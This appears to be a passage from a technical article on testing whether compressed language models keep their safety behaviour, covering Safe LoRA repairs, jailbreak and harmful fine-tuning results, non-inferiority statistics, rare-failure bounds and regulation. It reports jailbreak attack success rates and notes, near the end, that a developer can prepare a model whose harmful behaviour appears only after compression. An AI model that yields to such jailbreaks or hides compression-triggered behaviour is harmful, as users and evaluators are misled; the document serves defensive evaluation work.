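A trained adapter can weaken safety even if compression did not. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) tested a remedy called Safe LoRA on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat compressed with GPTQ. Safe LoRA compares the chat model's weights with the base model's to find a safety-aligned subspace, a set of directions associated with safety training. It projects the adapter onto this subspace, which removes the part that points elsewhere, and uses the projected version where it differs too much from the original adapter.

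Le trained the adapter on 1,000 dialogues to summarise and 100 harmful examples. Attacks succeeded 83.65% of the time with the ordinary adapter and 0.19% of the time with the projected one. Summary quality hardly changed, with scores of 44.39 and 44.07.

Tan and colleagues got a much weaker result with Safe LoRA. On an uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with 10% harmful examples, it lowered the harmful score only from 44.2% to 34.0%. The share of harmful data was similar to Le's, so the training task or the method's settings probably explain the difference. An engineer would need to test the method on their own setup before expecting Le's result.

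Projection also cannot restore a refusal that compression destroyed, whatever settings are used, because it changes the adapter, not the compressed weights. Le suggests building a subspace from the compressed weights but has not tested this.

It is probably better to project only the change that later training made to a clustered model's low-rank correction than to project the whole correction. Much of the compression error may lie outside the safety subspace, and projecting the whole correction would remove the part that repairs that error.

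### How a repair can mislead

A repair can look better than it is if the engineer tests it on the same prompts used to build it. Chen and colleagues took their harmful examples from AdvBench and measured attack success on AdvBench. Wee and colleagues compared seven values for the number of tokens in their second term and reported the one with the highest SafetyBench score. Those scores did not rise smoothly (57.4% with 50 tokens, 59.1% with 100, 60.1% with 500), so some of the gain may be luck.

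Engineers can avoid this with three separate sets of prompts: one to build the repair, one to choose its settings and one to test the final model once. The sets should come from different sources, because randomly splitting one source can put nearly identical prompts in both the repair set and the test set.

A repair can also raise refusals of harmful requests by making the model more likely to refuse any request. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless requests that resemble them. Compression lowers refusals of the harmful requests to 75. A repair then raises them to 95, but it also raises refusals of the harmless requests to 30. If only the refusal rate on harmful requests is reported, the repair looks like a complete success. General tests such as AlpacaEval may miss the problem because few of their questions sound dangerous.

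Broken text can also make a repair look more effective than it is. In the study by Al Hakim and colleagues, one compressed version of Gemma-7B wrote only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two automatic classifiers scored its attack success at 100%. Any repair that made this model coherent would have appeared to make it much safer.

Training meant to recover ordinary accuracy can also remove refusals. Chen and colleagues used QLoRA to train adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless conversations, and attack success rose from 0.3% to 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. As with AQLM, the similar results at both precisions suggest that rounding was not the main cause. The system prompt may account for part of the rise.

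Compressed models may be especially prone to losing safety during further training. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose it much more easily than full-precision ones, and attributes this to rounding errors that first shift the model's safety behaviour and then distort the course of training. Le's figures do not show the same pattern. After harmful training, attack success was 83.65% for the compressed model and 89.42% for the uncompressed one. But both models had lost nearly all their resistance, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference.

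The training text for a clustered model's recovery adapter should include refusals and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Engineers should test the model before and after training the adapter. Any safety repair should come last, because later training on ordinary text could undo it.

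## Deciding whether the compressed model may be deployed

An engineer should approve a compressed model only if tests show that no important behaviour has worsened by more than a margin fixed in advance. A small test can miss a large loss, so failing to find a difference is not enough. A convincing test for common failures takes one or two thousand prompts per behaviour, while ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts.

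### The order of the checks

1. Write down the behaviours to test, the largest acceptable loss in each, the prompts and the scoring rules.
2. Assemble what users will get: the final files, the software version, the chat template, the precision of the key-value cache and the sampling settings.
3. Run the original and compressed models on the same prompts.
4. Test safety and quality in parallel, so that a good quality score cannot postpone or replace a safety test.
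5. Read every case that the original model passed and the compressed model failed.
6. Apply the rules from the first step.
7. Repeat the tests after any change to the clusters, the rank of the correction, the adapters or the software.

The margin, or the largest acceptable loss, is set before testing because it is a decision about how much harm to accept. If a service receives 50,000 harmful requests a day, a drop of 2 percentage points in the refusal rate means 1,000 more harmful answers a day. Someone who has already seen a loss of 2.4 points will be tempted to call 3 points acceptable.

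Scoring rules can matter more than compression. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and one uncompressed model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for the same answers.

Differences in software version can also change whether a compressed model passes. In Ferrara's bias study, a 2.8-bit model endorsed stereotypes 3.5 points more often than the original when continuing articles, which exceeded the study's limit of 3 points. However, the two models had run on different versions of the same program. When both ran on the same version, the increase was 2.3 points, which was within the limit.

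Changing a single setting can weaken a model's refusals even when its weights stay the same. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. Operators can make these models faster by using fewer experts per token. When Qwen1.5-MoE used three experts per token instead of four, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 18.4 percentage points under a jailbreak that told it not to refuse. There was no net change for harmful requests without a jailbreak. Plain requests and jailbreaks therefore need separate tests, each with its own margin.

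The compressed model also needs a safety test in each language its users speak, because *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found that quantization can reduce safety more in other languages than in English.

Each new compression run also needs its own tests. Singh compressed four models five times each with GPTQ and with AWQ, drawing new calibration passages from the same collection each time. MMLU accuracy varied by 1.2 to 6.4 points between draws. K-means with random starting centroids could cause similar variation, but Singh did not test clustering.

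Evaluators should always compare the compressed model with the original model, not with the last approved version. If four successive updates each lose 1.5 points, every one could pass a test that allows a 2-point loss from the previous version, but the final model would be 6 points worse than the original.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose an engineer tests both models on 100 harmful requests, and the compressed model answers six that the original refused and refuses one that the original answered. An exact test of whether changes in the two directions are equally likely gives a p-value of 0.125, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the refusal rate fell by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 10, so the test cannot distinguish an unchanged model from one that refuses about 10 fewer of every 100 harmful requests.

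A smaller test makes this problem worse. With only 20 requests, almost no realistic loss would be statistically significant, so approving every model that shows no significant loss gives engineers a reason to test less.

Many published comparisons are too small to show whether compression changed a model's performance. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models on ordinary benchmarks. In 71% of them, the results neither showed a significant difference nor established that the two models' scores were within 2 points of each other.

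Even a rule with a stated margin can pass a damaged model because the test was too small. In Ferrara's study, a model fails if stereotype endorsements rise by at least 3 points and the confidence interval lies entirely above zero. A model with a rise of 6 points would therefore pass if the test were so small that the interval included zero. The rule is suited to finding clear damage, and Ferrara states that staying within the margin "does not establish equivalence".

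### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test assumes that the compressed model is unacceptably worse until the results show otherwise. Let b be the number of prompts that only the compressed model fails, c the number that only the original fails, and n the number of prompts. The net loss d and its standard error are:

d = (b − c) ÷ n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) ÷ n

The compressed model passes if d + 1.96 × SE is below the margin. If the true loss equals the margin, the model has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

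The engineer also has to choose a large enough sample. If the compressed model is truly no worse, the number of prompts that gives it a 90% chance of passing is:

n = q × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ m²

Here q is the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction, and m is the margin. With 5% of prompts changing outcome and a 2-point margin, the calculation is 0.05 × 10.5 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,300 prompts for each behaviour. Because the margin is squared, halving it to 1 point raises the number fourfold:

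| Prompts that change outcome | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 230 | 530 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 580 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 2,600 | 10,500 |

A pilot run on separate prompts can be used to estimate q. Testing both models on the same prompts requires fewer prompts, because b + c counts only those that one model passes and the other fails. On the benchmarks that Singh examined, using a different set of prompts for each model would typically have required about four times as many.

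These sample sizes assume that compression causes no true loss. If the compressed model is really 1 point worse, showing that it is within 2 points of the original takes about 5,200 prompts instead of 1,300, because the true loss is only 1 point below the margin.

Singh's own tables give smaller sample sizes because they allow a 5% error and aim for 80% power, the chance that an unchanged model passes. The tables are meant for showing that a model is neither worse nor better by more than the margin, but their sample sizes are too small for that because the formula fits a one-sided test. At the listed sizes, an unchanged model would pass the two-sided test only about 60% of the time.

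Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues provide a rare example of this kind of test applied to refusals. Their remedy uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then fewer for the rest. They fixed the analysis in advance, allowed a rise of 3 points in harmful answers and tested three models on 889 new requests under the same jailbreak:

| Model | Rise with fewer experts throughout | Rise with the remedy | Within the 3-point margin? |
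|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | Not shown |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not pass because, although its rise of 2.6 points was below the 3-point margin, the uncertainty around that rise extended beyond it. Runs of the same unmodified model on a smaller set of 472 prompts differed by up to 2.75 points, so a set of that size would be a poor choice for testing against a 2-point margin.

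The formulas rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when only a handful of prompts change outcome. An interval designed for small paired counts, such as Tango's, is safer in that case. The formulas also need adjusting when many prompts are paraphrases of one another, because their results are correlated. For such clustered data, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test for two models evaluated on the same prompts.

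If the engineer samples several answers per prompt, they can compute each prompt's share of failed answers under each model, subtract one share from the other, and use the variance of these differences in place of q. Taking the majority verdict for each prompt is simpler, but it counts a request that succeeds in 8 of 20 runs as refused. *The Instability of Safety* found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and that using three answers raised this to 95%.

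A release usually depends on several behaviours. If the model must pass every test, the chance of wrongly approving a model with an unacceptable loss stays at about 2.5% or less, but the chance of wrongly rejecting a good model grows with the number of tests. With six independent tests at 90% power, an unchanged model passes all six only 53% of the time. Raising that pass rate to 90% takes about 2,100 prompts per behaviour instead of 1,300.

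### Bounding rare failures

Some failures are too serious for a margin of a percentage point or two. For these, the engineer needs an upper limit on how often the compressed model fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the "rule of three":

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes 29,956. A test with no failures on the 520 requests in AdvBench rules out only failure rates above one in 174.

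If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the engineer would need about 47,000 trials to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials, so the plan has to state in advance what happens after one failure. Fixing the answer to that one prompt and keeping the other 29,999 results is not a valid test of the repaired model.

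The rule depends on several assumptions about the trials:

- **The prompts are independent.** Suppose 30,000 prompts consist of families of 25 paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. By the standard correction that Kaur describes, they carry about as much information as 8,800 independent prompts, which gives an upper limit of roughly one in 2,900.
- **Repeated answers do not count as new prompts.** One hundred answers to each of 300 prompts make 30,000 answers. But if the model fails on only one kind of prompt in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 is of that kind.
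- **The judge detects every failure.** If it misses half of them, the upper limit doubles.
- **The prompts resemble those that users will send.** A clean result limits the failure rate only for the kind of prompt in the test.

Kaur measured how far the last assumption holds for AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. On a measure of shared wording, prompts in these sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, and real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely. There appears to be no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

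Testing each prompt only a few times can be misleading. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of answers per prompt. The failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature 0.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Researchers are trying to estimate how often rare failures occur without running tens of thousands of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. It then extrapolates from how this probability grows among the most dangerous prompts.

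If p is the probability for the most dangerous prompt expected among n prompts, their method assumes that −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n. In practice, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Most dangerous prompt in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
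| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten most dangerous prompts in samples of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. In their misuse tests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also relies on the deployed model receiving the same kind of prompts as the test set.

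An engineer could make this forecast for both the original and the compressed model. A much higher forecast failure rate for the compressed model would be a good reason to hold the release. But the forecasts are off by up to a factor of ten in most cases and by more in others, so they could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

Other methods estimate the failure probability for a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common. It then weights each harmful answer by how likely the real model is to write it:

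estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ P(answer) ÷ U(answer), summed over the harmful answers

P is the probability under the model being tested, and U is the probability under the unsafe version. The method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it does not find the dangerous prompts. Taking 500 samples for one prompt therefore cannot replace testing 30,000 different prompts.

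*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the model being tested, so it needs no unsafe version. The method repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers whose internal activations suggest that a failure is likely.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing estimators can collapse to zero or become systematically biased for the rarest events, so an estimate of zero does not prove that the compressed model is safe. For now, these estimators are most useful for finding reasons to delay a release, and approving one still requires direct trials.

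### A worked decision

The table shows results for an imaginary chat model with clustered query and key matrices and a rank-128 correction. A behaviour passes if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the result is undecided.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Newly failed | Newly passed | Loss in points (95% interval) | Margin | Verdict |
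|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing plain harmful requests | 1,400 | 30 | 26 | 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.3) | 2 | Pass |
| Refusing under jailbreaks | 1,400 | 118 | 41 | 5.5 (3.8 to 7.2) | 2 | Fail |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 1,400 | 48 | 29 | 1.4 (0.1 to 2.6) | 2 | Undecided |
| Keeping personal details private | 1,400 | 22 | 19 | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.1) | 1 | Undecided |
| Recognising emergencies in Amharic | 300 | 9 | 6 | 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) | 2 | Undecided |
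| Answering ordinary questions | 3,000 | 150 | 141 | 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.4) | 2 | Pass |

The model cannot be deployed, because it fails on jailbreaks, and good results on the other tests do not compensate for that. The engineer needs to repair it, for example with a different correction, and then run all six tests again, since the repair could change any of the behaviours they measure.

Even if the compressed model had passed the jailbreak test, the undecided rows would still block its release, but each needs a different response. The Amharic test is too small. About 1,300 prompts should be enough if 5% of outcomes change and there is no true loss. The privacy test has a stricter margin, and about 3,100 prompts would probably settle it if compression has done no harm.

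Over-refusal is harder to resolve by testing. The interval lies above zero, so the model has probably become worse, but the loss may or may not be acceptable. If the true loss is 1.4 points, showing that it is below 2 would take about 14,000 prompts, so repairing the model may take less work.

Engineers should not keep adding prompts and rechecking until a test passes, because every extra check is another chance to pass by luck. They can instead plan two checks from the start and allow a 1.25% chance of error at each, which keeps the total at or below 2.5%.

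The engineer should read the newly failed cases even when the compressed model passes. Suppose 12 of the 30 newly failed harmful requests concern self-harm, and the test contains 60 self-harm requests. The model then newly fails a fifth of the requests on that subject, although the overall loss is only 0.3 points. Because the engineer found this pattern after seeing the results, the next step is to test the model on new self-harm prompts. There is no reason to deploy it before that test is finished.

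Suppose the imaginary model also gave no dangerous answers to 12,000 requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon. That puts an upper limit of about one in 4,000 on the rate of dangerous answers. If the plan requires a rate below one in 10,000, the test doesn't settle whether the model meets it.

### What screening tools can decide

Quick checks can save work by ruling out a bad model early or showing where to look, but none is strong enough to justify approving one.

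| Tool | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | That a model is broken | That refusals or rare abilities survived |
| Layer-by-layer measurements | Which matrices need more clusters or a higher rank | Whether the finished model refuses |
| Changes in refusal wording | Which models need full testing first | That a model with familiar wording is safe |
| A 20-prompt diagnostic for cache compression | Which repair to try | Whether the repair worked |
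| A forecast of rare failures | That a release should wait | That a rare failure will not happen |

Kadadekar's refusal-wording screen caught all ten dangerous models, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its detection rate extends down to 72%. Kadadekar recommends using it only to send models to direct safety testing. Similarly, 20 refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%, so a short diagnostic like Xu and colleagues' cannot replace a full test.

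### Who is responsible for testing

Developers usually evaluate the uncompressed model, but Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. He proposes that evaluators name the configuration users will get, including its precision. This would take little effort and would let a buyer see whether the tested and shipped files are the same.

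His later results support a narrower warning than the article gave. In the models he tested, the share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined a stereotype fell by at most 1.1 points at about 4 bits per weight and above, but by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. A missing precision label therefore matters most for strongly compressed models. Almost all of these models were quantized, though, so the safe range for channel clustering could be different.

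The evidence covers what developers publish more than what their internal policies require. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documents. None came with a margin set in advance or with the individual answers needed to check the claim. Singh does not conclude that the claims are false. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from developers of leading models and found only one harm measure with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

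Current rules do not appear to specifically require testing of compressed versions. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, companies that sign the code must have independent evaluators test their models. One exemption covers a model that the company can show is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries of safety reports.

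A company might use these exemptions for a compressed copy of an approved model. The decision depends partly on whether the copy performs comparably on benchmarks, but similar average scores are weak evidence that it still refuses the requests the original refused. A non-inferiority test for each behaviour would be much better evidence.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The California Legislature uses the same phrase in its analysis of the bill. It is unclear from this wording whether compression counts as a substantial modification. The answer may depend on the method, since merging channels in every layer changes far more of the model than rounding its weights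 to 8 bits.

The law also covers only developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review. By the usual estimate, training Llama-2-7B took less than a thousandth of that. The definition refers to training, so it also seems to exclude someone who only compresses another developer's model.

When one party trains a model and another compresses it, the compressed model may go untested. The original developer may never see the compressed file, and the person who made it may have no legal duty to test it. But that person is best placed to test it, because they have the exact file and can usually run the original alongside it for comparison. Safety tests on the original model are not a substitute, because a developer can prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after compression.

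Whoever releases a clustered model can make its evaluation checkable by publishing a short record with it:

- a cryptographic hash that identifies the tested files
- the bits per weight, number of clusters, rank and any adapters
- the software version, cache precision, system prompt and sampling settings
- the margin for each behaviour and the date on which the tester fixed it
- the numbers of prompts, answers per prompt, newly failed cases and newly passed cases
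- the pass or fail label for each prompt, with the text of dangerous answers withheld
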